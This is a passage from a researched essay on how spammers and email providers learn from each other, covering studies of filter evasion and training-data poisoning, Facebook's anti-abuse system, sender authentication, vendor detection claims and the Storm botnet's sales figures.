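Lowd and Meek then tried the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but chooses its weights specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. The attacker could change only words from a fixed list. They ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times.

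| Filter | Word list | Words changed (median) | Queries (median) | Queries (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

At least half the time, the attacker's message had at most 17% more changes than the minimum needed. The figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a useful starting point, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could probably get around this problem, and that someone who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

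A spammer who sends a million messages a day sends 25,000 in about half an hour, but a message to a stranger counts as a query only if the spammer learns how the filter classified it. The attacker in this experiment sends every query to an account it can open, and a provider could easily notice an account that received 25,000 nearly identical spams.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much a filter's feedback helps a spammer. Without feedback, a spammer who chose words well could get half of the blocked spam past either filter they tested by adding 150 words or fewer. By sending test queries to the filter, the spammer could do the same with 30 words.

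The 150-word figure overstates how well a spammer can do without feedback, because it assumes the best word list for each filter, which the spammer couldn't identify without testing. With words typical of Reuters news articles, a spammer had to add only 112 to beat naive Bayes but 735 to beat maximum entropy. With words from Usenet discussions, it took 257 to beat naive Bayes and 149 to beat maximum entropy.

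The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but a spammer who could send it test messages and see the results needed to change fewer words to get past it. It gave some words very large weights, which made it accurate but also gave the spammer more to exploit. A filter's performance on ordinary spam is therefore a poor guide to its performance against a spammer who can test it.

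Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, although some of that was due to users' labelling mistakes. The filters were easier to beat when set to 5%. Real providers block far less legitimate mail than that, which would have helped spammers who tested messages as well as those who were simply lucky. On the other hand, neither filter changed during the attack. Lowd and Meek had preliminary evidence that frequent retraining helped the filters, but left open whether what a spammer learned one day would still be useful the next.

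### What could spammers see?

The easiest way for a sender to get feedback was to run a private copy of the filter. Anyone could download SpamAssassin or SpamBayes and test messages at home, with immediate results and no risk of a provider noticing. Words found this way can also get spam past other filters. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which an attacker with little or no knowledge of the target filter still found words that got spam past it. But a private copy lacked the recipient's mail history and the provider's latest blacklists. The SpamAssassin rule that kept working for a year after publication suggests that many spammers didn't test their messages.

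A test account at a large provider gave the sender more realistic feedback, showing within minutes whether a message had reached the inbox or the junk folder. This was a reliable guide to where other users would receive the message if the filter treated all users alike, but a much less reliable one if the filter learned from each user's mail.

If a server refused a message during delivery, the sending computer got an error code at once, but the reason might be a full mailbox, a dead address or a blacklisted sender rather than the wording. A bounce sent later went to the return address, which spammers usually forged, so it usually didn't reach them. If the filter put the message in a junk folder, the sender got no error at all.

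Web bugs and clicks showed that a person had opened the message, usually within hours or days. The sender could learn very little from silence, because the filter might have blocked the message, or the recipient might have deleted it unread or switched off remote images.

Spammers cared most about sales, but sales were also the slowest signal. Suppose a spammer makes ten sales per million messages and wants to know whether a new version is better. If its true sales rate is 20% higher, a million copies should bring two more sales than a million of the old version, but chance alone typically moves each count by about three. For the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, the spammer needs to send about 22 million copies of each version, which takes 44 days at a million messages a day. By then the filter has probably changed. A version that doubled sales would stand out after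 1.2 million copies of each, in less than three days. Spammers could therefore detect a big improvement from sales figures, but hardly the small ones that practice mostly produces.

Some evidence suggests that spammers did not use the feedback they had. Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Yet Process Software, quoted by Graham-Cumming, wrote that such tricks had little or no success and still appeared very frequently. The company sold a Bayesian filter, so it had an interest in saying the tricks failed.

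The trick may also have worked against some filters. Graham-Cumming reports that *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) described getting spam past SpamBayes by adding 100 random words or 50 common ones, while the same methods failed against the CRM-114 filter. Critics pointed out that the test messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on. Still, a spammer facing many different filters could get a few successes from a trick that usually backfired, and the totals wouldn't show which filters it had worked on.

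### Corrupting the training data

Attackers can also mistrain a filter that learns from incoming mail, which is called poisoning. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on everyone's mail, with the attacker's messages correctly labelled as spam.

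The attack works because the attacker's messages are correctly labeled as spam. The attacker fills them with words that people use in ordinary mail. The filter learns that these words appear in spam and begins to block real messages that contain them. Eventually users get so tired of searching for lost mail that they turn the filter off.

Nelson and colleagues started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. Each attack message contained 90,000 words common on Usenet. Afterwards, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because the attack messages were so long. When the researchers doubled the number of attack messages, those messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

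A second version of the attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of the words in that message and sent 300 emails to an organisation with 5,000 training messages. Guessing 30% of a message's words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets, although there were only 20.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measured how much each new message harmed the filter's accuracy and excluded harmful messages from its training data. It caught every message from the first attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. It failed against the second attack because the damage appeared only when the target message arrived. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that the defence might be worth adding, and Van Gasse (2008, *interesting paper*) replied that choosing training messages by hand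 already achieved something similar.

Poisoning can also help spam get through. Graham-Cumming tested a filter that retrained itself on its own classifications. He flooded it with spams containing a single made-up word, which gradually made every genuine spam word count for less. Getting 101 of 3,417 ordinary spams delivered took 341,700 of these messages. He concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or possible to defeat.

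A bulk spammer has another reason not to pay to ruin a filter, since every other spammer who writes to the same people would benefit too. The attack on a single message makes more sense because the attacker keeps the whole reward, but it sabotages one organisation and has little to do with sending cheap messages to millions of people.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Academic attacks have continued to succeed in tests. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites a method that got altered spam past machine-learning filters more than 90% of the time. The method used gradients, which are calculated from a model's internal workings and show which small changes to an input would most affect the model's classification.

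*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares this kind of research with what security companies see. The researchers asked a company that detects phishing websites for pages its system could not classify confidently. In July 2022 the system examined hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 such cases to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to confuse the detector.

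The attackers used crude methods. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred its logo in 23, cropped images in 20 and left out the company's name in 16. Phishers had used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues could not prove how attackers had made any particular page, but saw no reason for them to do heavy computation when a blurred logo worked.

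The sample is limited, though, because the analysts received only pages the detector was uncertain about. If an attack had worked perfectly, the detector would have confidently rated the page as harmless and no analyst would have seen it. The evidence shows that many attackers use simple methods with some success, but it can't rule out a few who use cleverer ones.

The experiments with queries are hard to repeat on a live service such as Facebook. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence there, which look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and finally forbidden content. The first layer is designed to stop anyone who sends many queries in a short time. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. The same post may also lead to a ban one time and no immediate reaction another time, so the spammer can't easily link a result to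 a change in wording.

Sending many posts can make it harder for a spammer to learn from a filter, because high volume is one of the signs defenders look for. Each post earns so little that a professional spammer has to send a great many, usually with automated tools, which ordinary users don't do. A spammer could avoid attention by posting slowly and imitating a real person, but would then have far fewer chances to test the filter and would probably earn too little to justify the effort.

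In a 2021 phishing competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each query returned an exact probability, which is much more informative than seeing only whether an email disappeared. Four teams beat every detector on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The team with the fewest queries relied on detailed knowledge of web code, while the team with the most seems to have automated the work. High volume can evidently make up for some lack of expertise, but only when every attempt gets an answer. The query counts also don't measure human effort. One person working alone needed 12 days and 608 queries, while the two winners finished on the last day of the 42-day competition.

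Few academic studies measure that kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% did not mention economics. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious features in common, not finding a change that fools the model. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a researcher in the field, replied that the aim had only been to show that some ways of detecting malware were much less secure and needed improvement, never to get past a complete commercial product.

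Later work on network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in computer traffic, mostly supports Apruzzese and colleagues. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion attacks are especially impractical when the detector keeps changing, a factor earlier reviews had not considered. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a real attacker can't see a detector's gradients and usually can't query it either, so the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly.

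But attackers can learn without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever worked best. Lowd and Meek's spammer used only a long series of yes-or-no answers. The fact that real attackers don't use gradients is therefore weak evidence that they aren't learning. Stronger evidence is that spammers rarely got clear answers, and that some kept using tricks they would have dropped with better feedback.

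## How do defenders learn from the same flood of attacks?

Spammers and email providers could in principle learn from the same traffic, but the provider sees far more of it. A spammer who sends a million messages gets a handful of sales and little other response. The provider has all of those messages, knows which computers sent them, and gets complaints from recipients within minutes.

### From a complaint to a blocked message

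The defender's loop starts when the filter lets some spam through and a few recipients press "report spam". Each report labels a message as an attack. The provider adds the labelled messages to its training data and retrains the filter, which then gives more weight to the words, links and sending computers that the reported messages have in common. Later copies score above the threshold and go to the junk folder. Users also label real mail by moving it out of the junk folder, and without those labels the provider would rarely find out about its false positives.

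At first, Microsoft trained a spam filter on email from twenty people, who collected and labelled their own messages by hand, and then left the filter unchanged for many months (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007, *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox*). This worked for a while because words like "free" and "money" remained reliable signs of spam. Once spammers began to work around such words, Microsoft needed more and newer email to train on. By 2007, its Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. Microsoft's engineers could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour.

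User complaints are a skewed sample of the mail because people report what annoys them. A provider gets a fairer sample, with plenty of legitimate mail, by picking messages itself and asking volunteers to label them. But volunteers will still label a fraudulent message as good if they believe it.

Spontaneous reports are also fairly noisy. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) studied employees who could report suspicious emails with a button. Phishing means impersonating a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or access. In the study, 68% of the reports were correct, or 79% if ordinary spam counts as correct. More than 60% of the people who reported anything were right at least 80% of the time, while 22% were always wrong, mostly people who had reported a single email. The study concluded that very high accuracy isn't crucial. That seems right for large campaigns, where a provider can wait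 for several reports of the same email, although a newsletter that thousands of people are tired of will also get many reports.

### Why size gives a campaign away

Suppose one recipient in a thousand reports a spam message, and the provider blocks a campaign the moment it receives the tenth report. Suppose also that the filter lets every copy through until then. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the defender's advantage grows with the size of the campaign.

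| Messages sent | Reports if nobody blocks them | Chance of no report at all | Delivered before the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | almost zero | nearly all |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | zero | about 10,000 |

Sending more than 10,000 messages gains the sender nothing. The million-message campaign reaches about as many people as one of 10,000, and it leaves the provider with a well-trained filter. The campaign sent to three people almost certainly adds nothing to the training data.

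Real providers don't react instantly, and a fast sender can exploit the delay. If a million messages arrive in an hour and retraining takes an hour, the whole campaign gets through before the new filter is ready. Spammers exploited a similar delay in blacklists, most of which updated hourly. According to Goodman and colleagues, some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before the block, then switched to another.

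A sender can also split the campaign into 10,000 versions of 100 copies each. Each version attracts a tenth of a report on average, so a filter that treats every version as a separate message learns almost nothing. But if all the versions link to the same website, the provider can pool the thousand reports and block the link. The sender therefore has to vary everything the messages share, and some of those things cost money to change.

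Matching programs make evasion harder by comparing new mail with known spam, such as messages that users have complained about or that have reached spam traps. A spammer who faces both a trained filter and a matching program has to find a message that beats the filter, then randomise the copies so that they no longer resemble each other but still beat the filter. Pooling also depends on one company seeing a large share of the messages, which doesn't happen on every channel.

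### Facebook's four phases

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) is the clearest published account of this contest from the defender's side. It describes the software that checked every action on Facebook, which ran 25 billion checks a day in March 2011. The paper divides the contest into four phases that repeat indefinitely.

| Phase | What is happening | Who is in control | What the defender tries to do |
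|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs and nobody has noticed it | Attacker | Shorten it with better user reports and anomaly detection |
| Detect | The defender has noticed and is building a response | Attacker | Shorten it by training and deploying filters faster |
| Defence | The response works and the attacker hasn't realised | Defender | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has realised and is working on a change | Defender | Lengthen it by relying on features that are expensive to change |

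The names are a little confusing, because the attacker is still in control during "detect" and the defender is in control during "mutate". Control depends on whether the attack is getting through. Noticing an attack doesn't stop it, and an attacker who is rewriting a message isn't earning anything from the old one.

Suppose an attacker earns $100 an hour while the attack works and spends $20 an hour around the clock on labour and rented computers. If attack and detection take up eight hours of a 24-hour cycle, the attacker earns $800, spends $480 and makes a $320 profit. If the defender cuts those eight hours to two, the attacker earns $200, still spends $480 and loses $280. The attacker successfully adapts once a day in both cases. This is why Stein and colleagues describe the defender's goal as making attacks unprofitable, which doesn't require stopping attackers from adapting.

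Their phishing example followed one coordinated attack for about 20 hours. The attacker started with a small set of hijacked accounts, which sent messages linking to a fake page. Some recipients typed in their passwords, and the attacker used their accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. The system detected it in hour 8 and responded immediately, then improved the response as it returned accounts to their owners. The number of messages fell as the attacker ran out of accounts.

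Most of the damage in an attack like this comes late. If the attack doubled every hour, detecting it in hour 5 would have caught it at an eighth of its size in hour 8. But Stein and colleagues chose this example, and a single attack can't show how quickly the system usually responded.

For the same reason, they accepted less accurate filters that they could deploy sooner. They would rather have a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If mistakes rise in proportion to the number of people affected, that means 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. An email provider that deletes messages would probably be more hesitant, since its mistakes affect people who had nothing to do with the attack.

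Facebook's attackers sometimes responded to a new protection within hours, according to an engineer who joined one of its anti-spam teams in early 2011. After Facebook got good at catching fake accounts that sent friend requests, one website for Russian brides created fake accounts that commented on public threads in the hope of receiving requests instead. Attacks usually started on Friday nights, when fewer engineers were at work. These attackers adapted much faster than the spammers who went on triggering a published SpamAssassin rule for a year, probably in large part because Facebook was a single valuable target and they could use their own accounts to see what still worked.

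### Making the attacker's experiments fail

An attacker needs feedback to know when to change methods, and the defender can tamper with it. Stein and colleagues left a suspected phishing account's messages visible to that account but hid them from everyone else. An attacker who checks the account sees nothing wrong and keeps paying to send messages that nobody else can see. According to Goodman and colleagues, some spammers did this kind of checking on Hotmail, watching their test accounts throughout a bulk mailing so they could change tactics.

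However, hidden responses also hide the defender's mistakes. A real user who doesn't know their messages are disappearing has no reason to complain, so the provider loses the label it would have got from a complaint about an ordinary block.

Defenders can run controlled experiments. Facebook's system could apply a new rule to most of the affected users, leave a small "holdout" group alone, and compare the two. If the rule labels certain friend requests as unwanted, the engineers can check how many of them the holdout group rejected. A spammer comparing two sales pitches rarely gets such clear feedback.

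The advice to defenders is to prefer features that are hard for attackers to change, even if another feature would make the filter slightly more accurate today. In a talk called *Protecting the Graph*, Stein (2011) said that "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" Phishers on Facebook first sent messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered those, they added punctuation, HTML and images. Facebook then used spam reports and the sending computers' IP addresses, and the phishers had to route their traffic through botnets and proxies around the world.

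Stein and colleagues concluded that attackers improve as protection improves, but their example supports a narrower conclusion. The phishers ended up with more elaborate equipment, but they needed it just to keep going, and Facebook destroyed that attack anyway. Nothing in the account suggests that each message earned more than before.

Features that are expensive for attackers to change aren't always available. Malware running on a victim's own computer uses the victim's IP address, so defenders can't use the address to detect it. One malware family, Koobface, got past the puzzles Facebook used to stop automated accounts by showing them to the computer's owner and warning that the system would shut down unless they were solved. Many owners solved them. The most effective defence Facebook found was to combine a basic message filter with user reports. If the filter flagged many of someone's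 messages as suspicious and many of their friends marked them as spam, their computer was probably infected.

Defenders can also build features from many people's actions. Facebook updated simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, within 10 to 15 milliseconds, but counting how many different users had posted a link could take up to a day. The defender has to wait longer for such a feature, but it also stays useful longer, because an attacker who can change the wording of a post in seconds would need a lot of accounts to alter a pattern across the whole site.

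### From words to senders

Email providers reached similar conclusions a few years earlier, after a long struggle with spammers over wording. Goodman and colleagues described two ways of hiding a word like "free" from a filter. The first was to replace a letter with its HTML code. This was easy to detect because ordinary letters rarely appear as codes in real mail, and its share of spam sent to Hotmail fell from 5% in 2003 to 0% by 2004. The second was the word-splitting trick, which has many variants, some of them hard to detect. Its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. In the Sophos traps, however, splitting words with comments declined for part of that time, so the trend may have depended on which tags researchers counted and whose mail they looked at.

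Something similar happened to Hotmail's filters as a whole. Some techniques worked well on a broad range of stored mail, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail only a few weeks old. Yet when Cormack's group tested old and new filters on old and new email, the age of the email made no material difference to how well the filters worked. Goodman and colleagues couldn't tell whether spam was getting harder to filter or spammers were "simply rotating from one technique to another".

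Spammers may have too many ways to disguise text for a filter that looks only at text to stop them. Many researchers therefore turned to things the sender can't easily hide, above all the IP address. At least one botnet operator rented out hijacked computers for $3 a month each, so a spammer would pay $3,000 a month for a thousand machines whose addresses blacklists might not yet include. That is cheap, but misspelling words to get past a text filter is free. Blacklists also block real mail when an honest sender inherits a blacklisted address or shares one with a spammer.

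The next step was authentication, which lets the receiving server check whether a message came from the domain in its address. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature to each message and publishes the key for checking it. With Sender ID, a Microsoft-backed standard from 2004, the domain publishes a list of computers allowed to send its mail. Almost 40% of legitimate email complied with Sender ID by 2007.

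Spammers were the first to adopt email authentication. They registered new domains and published the right records, which correctly showed that their spam came from those domains. Authentication still makes it harder for spammers to impersonate a bank or shop, which matters more here because it was never meant to identify spam directly. It also lets filters build a reputation for each domain, so they can treat a domain with a long history of wanted mail differently from one registered yesterday.

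Google's description of Gmail's spam filtering focuses mostly on the sender and on what recipients do. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists characteristics of the IP address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated, and user input, such as marking a message as spam or indicating that a sender's mail belongs in the inbox. Leave Me Alone, an email company, relays Google's advice that senders should keep their spam rate below 0.1% and avoid reaching 0.3%, so three complaints per thousand messages can get an otherwise legitimate company into trouble. According to TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users*, Gmail has also begun to permanently refuse bulk mail that breaks the sender rules, so it doesn't even reach the junk folder.

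Authentication can't stop fraud that uses genuine messages. Proton's *Scammers are weaponizing Google Account recovery emails* (2026) describes scammers who exploit real security emails from Google and pair them with a phone call from someone pretending to work there. Proton runs a competing mail service, but the weakness it describes is real. The emails pass every check on their origin because Google did send them, and a filter that blocked them would lock people out of their accounts.

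### What Google and Microsoft report

Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. It repeated the figure for phishing and malware in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (September 2025). An older ITPro article, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, gave the same number and put spam at 50% to 70% of the messages Gmail received. The 99.9% figure doesn't show whether filtering has improved since then, because a filter that misses 0.09% and one that misses 0.01% both block "more than 99.9%".

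Google also says on its product page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, that it blocks nearly 10 million spam emails every minute, or about 14 billion a day. If that is 99.9% of the total, about 14 million a day get through. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, so each would receive roughly one spam email every six months. Many users would probably find this hard to believe. This may be partly because people call a lot of legal marketing spam, but the larger problem is that Google can count a missed message only if it later learns that the message was spam.

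Wen (2024), who works on Gmail, reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. The drop could mean that fewer scams reached inboxes or that users recognised fewer of them. Wen expected a second wave as attackers adjusted.

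The thousandfold increase in reviews matters for the loop because a person or a machine has to decide which reports to believe. Microsoft (2026) made a similar change in November 2025, when it introduced an AI system that reduces its reliance on manual review of the emails customers submit. It also sells customers an AI agent that sorts phishing reports from their employees, and says analysts who use it identify 6.5 times as many malicious alerts.

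Microsoft also compares its filter, Defender, with other companies' products. Between February and April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer high-severity threats before delivery than the best rival email gateway. Adding another company's product on top of Defender caught only 0.13% more malicious messages on average and 0.28% more spam, compared with 16.85% more promotional mail. Of the malicious messages removed after delivery, Defender removed 96%, up from 70.8% in the previous quarter.

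These are shares of the threats that somebody eventually recognised. Microsoft said its first benchmark used combined threat signals from organisations that ran both Defender and a rival gateway, so an attack that both products missed and nobody reported would not count as a miss for either. Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* argues that people misread the comparison, because the company's product examines messages before delivery and ideally leaves little to remove afterwards, which makes it look inactive on a chart of removals. Both companies sell email security products, and readers can infer little about filtering as a whole from either set of figures.

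Removing messages after delivery solves part of the delay problem, because the provider can take back a message once the first reports arrive, but it doesn't help people who have already clicked. Facebook had an equivalent for links, with the same limitation. Stein's talk described a system that routed clicks through Facebook's own servers, so a link that looked harmless when posted could still trigger a warning when someone else clicked it hours later.

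### Keeping up without forgetting

Retraining is difficult because the filter has to learn new attacks while still recognising old ones. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse* points out that an abuse filter constantly needs fresh examples, whereas a program that recognises cats can use the same photographs for years.

*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) proposes a design for coping with adversarial drift, the change in attacks as attackers react to the filter. According to a summary by Baqazi, the paper recommends training a separate classifier for each family of attacks and combining the results. If fake pharmacies change their wording, the provider retrains the pharmacy classifier and leaves the one for bank phishing alone. The paper calls this "isolation". It should also limit poisoning, since an attacker who corrupts the training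 examples for one family damages only that family's classifier.

How well this works depends on the mail used to train each classifier. If the provider trains the pharmacy classifier to distinguish pharmacy spam from all other mail, including other kinds of spam, a change in bank phishing can still affect it. Training it against only legitimate mail prevents this.

Kantchelian and colleagues' other requirement was responsiveness, meaning that once an analyst labels an important new attack, the next version of the filter should classify it correctly. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it may leave one message misclassified to improve accuracy on thousands of others. Designers usually have good reason to allow such errors, since a model that fits every example perfectly may do badly on new ones, and some labels are wrong. Kantchelian and colleagues suggested adding a blacklist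 and a whitelist around the model, so that a confirmed attack stays blocked regardless of the model's output.

Kantchelian and colleagues also tested how drift affects measurements of accuracy, using malware with a record of when each sample appeared. They split the data in mid-April, with 60,000 malicious samples in each period. Researchers often shuffle all their samples and test on a random portion, so the detector trains on malware that appeared after some of the samples it is tested on. Kantchelian and colleagues advised against this because a real detector can't be trained on attacks that haven't happened yet.

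More recent work on malware gives some support to the separate-families design. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) found that measures of drift tracked changes in accuracy more consistently when a classifier distinguished between two malware families than when it distinguished one family from harmless files. The stable features of harmless files may hide the drift. Even with two malware families, the average correlation was only about 0.4, so a provider that used such a measure to decide when to retrain would often misjudge the timing.

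Human labels remain scarce, so it matters which samples experts examine. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller and colleagues, 2015), which involved several of the same researchers, tested ways of choosing those samples. Over two and a half years of dated samples, a better method detected 17 percentage points more malware than a standard approach, which sends experts the cases the detector is least sure about. Filters also need someone else to identify their mistakes. The paper cites work on a detector of malicious JavaScript that had to learn from its own verdicts over time, which proved unworkable.

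### When the labels are wrong or missing

Attackers can also supply false labels. Somebody with a few thousand fake accounts can report a competitor's mail as spam or move their own spam out of the junk folder. Stein and colleagues countered this by limiting how many reports each account could make and by giving more weight to reporters whose earlier reports were accurate. An attacker can build a good reputation by reporting real spam, but that takes time and gives the provider accurate labels.

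False positives are harder to study than missed spam, because people seldom look for a message they don't know they were sent. Advertisers do notice when they're blocked. According to heise's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*, Google wrongly blocked 80% fewer advertisers that year. The figure comes without a baseline and covers only mistakes that came to light.

Defenders learn least from attacks that nobody reports. In *Phishing in Organizations*, only 6% of the employees who fell for a simulated attack, for example by giving away a password, immediately reported the email. That rate produces plenty of reports when an attack has thousands of victims, but when it has only one, the provider will most likely hear nothing until money goes missing, and perhaps not even then.

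Rare attacks also give defenders few examples to learn from, even after someone has found them. An article in SecurityWeek compares the problem to training a program to recognise bears carrying assault rifles, which are worrying but hardly ever photographed. Most malicious email is crude and repetitive, and the article reports that less than 0.1% of unwanted mail gets past existing systems.

A provider can reach that figure while missing every targeted attack. Suppose a million bulk spams and 100 individually researched messages arrive on the same day. The filter stops all but 900 of the bulk spams but none of the researched messages. It lets through 1,000 of 1,000,100 messages, so the provider can truthfully say it blocks more than 99.9% of them.

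## Did adaptation make spam more profitable?

A spammer who gets more messages past a filter has gained only if the extra deliveries bring in more money than they cost. The sender's profit is

N × (d × c × v − s) − F

where N is the number of messages sent, d is the share that reach an inbox, c is the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale, v is the profit on each sale before the cost of sending, s is the cost of sending one message, and F is fixed costs such as software.

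The part in brackets is the average gain per message. If it is positive, every extra message adds to the profit, so the sender should send as many as possible. If it is negative, extra messages add to the loss.

Suppose a spammer sends a million messages a day, and one in every 10,000 delivered messages leads to a $40 sale. Sending costs $80 per million messages, and fixed costs are $100 a day. Now suppose a better filter cuts the share of messages delivered from 10% to 1%.

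| | Old filter | New filter | New filter, ten times the volume | The same, with cheaper sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1 million | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share delivered | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Sales | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue | $400 | $40 | $400 | $400 |
| Cost of sending | $80 | $80 | $800 | $100 |
| Profit after fixed costs | $220 | −$140 | −$500 | $200 |

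The spammer has to send ten times as many messages to earn the same revenue, which increases the loss at the old price of sending. The business survives only if sending becomes much cheaper, as in this example, where the price falls to $10 per million messages. The spammer then makes slightly less profit than before, and each message brings in a tenth as much revenue, but anyone who counted only messages would see a tenfold rise in spam and might conclude that the spammer was winning.

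*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives much the same history of spam, in which content filters forced spammers to send more of it. By then, one estimate put the total at over 120 billion messages a day.

### A botnet's sales figures

Spammers don't publish their financial accounts, so for years the only evidence of how many messages it took to make a sale was anecdotal. Kanich and colleagues measured the number by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet, without sending any spam of their own.

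Storm's master servers sent each hijacked computer a message template, a list of addresses and a list of links to insert, all passed through intermediate machines called proxies. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies, and rewrote the instructions passing through them so that the links led to websites the researchers had built. This didn't change how much spam Storm sent or who received it. Anyone who clicked on a pharmacy link reached a close copy of the real shop, and the copy showed an error message at the checkout. The researchers never took card details, so they counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

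Over 26 days in March and April 2008, Storm sent 347,590,389 of these pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million, or 24%. The site had 10,522 visits from real people, and 28 of them tried to buy something. That is a conversion rate of 0.0000081%, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages.

The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in around $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. A full year at the active rate would have brought in about $3.5 million. These estimates for the pharmacy campaign are far below the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM employee had been widely quoted as saying Storm was making.

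The pharmacy probably kept about half of the revenue, which leaves the spammer with roughly $4 per million messages. Hiring someone else to send spam cost a little under $80 per million, so a spammer who did that would have lost about $76 on each million. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The campaign's address lists had almost the same mix of email providers as those Storm used to spread its own malware, which supports this. The operators' main cost would then have been the labour of two or three good programmers.

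At those prices, a well-organised team could make money from cheap spam, but an amateur who rented the same service had no realistic chance of doing so. This is closer to selection than to learning, since people who couldn't send cheaply would have had to leave the business.

With only 28 sales, chance could easily have made the number 18 or 40, and the researchers warned against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns. In 2003 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Howard Carmack, known as the Buffalo Spammer, had made sales at a rate of 0.036% on ten million messages for a herbal stimulant, about 4,500 times Storm's rate. The products and recipients were different, and the older figure is a newspaper's account of one man, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of decline. But the gap is so large that sales per message probably fell, whether because of filters, worse address lists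 or warier readers.

### Where the sales came from

The researchers had also added their test accounts to Storm's address lists. Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 14,600 into the inbox and Yahoo one in 58,000. Hotmail let none through. A commercial filter in the researchers' department, with slightly looser settings than usual, let through one in 760.

If every recipient had had a filter as good as Gmail's, only about 24,000 of the messages would have reached an inbox, and recipients would have had to click on nearly half of them to produce 10,522 visits. Most of the visitors therefore probably had weaker filters or none, although some may have found the messages in their junk folders. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. Kanich and colleagues thought differences in filtering and in users' awareness of spam explained most of this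 variation, because the pattern across countries was similar for Storm's different campaigns.

The Storm botnet's programmers built an elaborate system to make every message look different. It hardly worked against the best filters, and the botnet made its money from people whose email providers hadn't kept their filters up to date.

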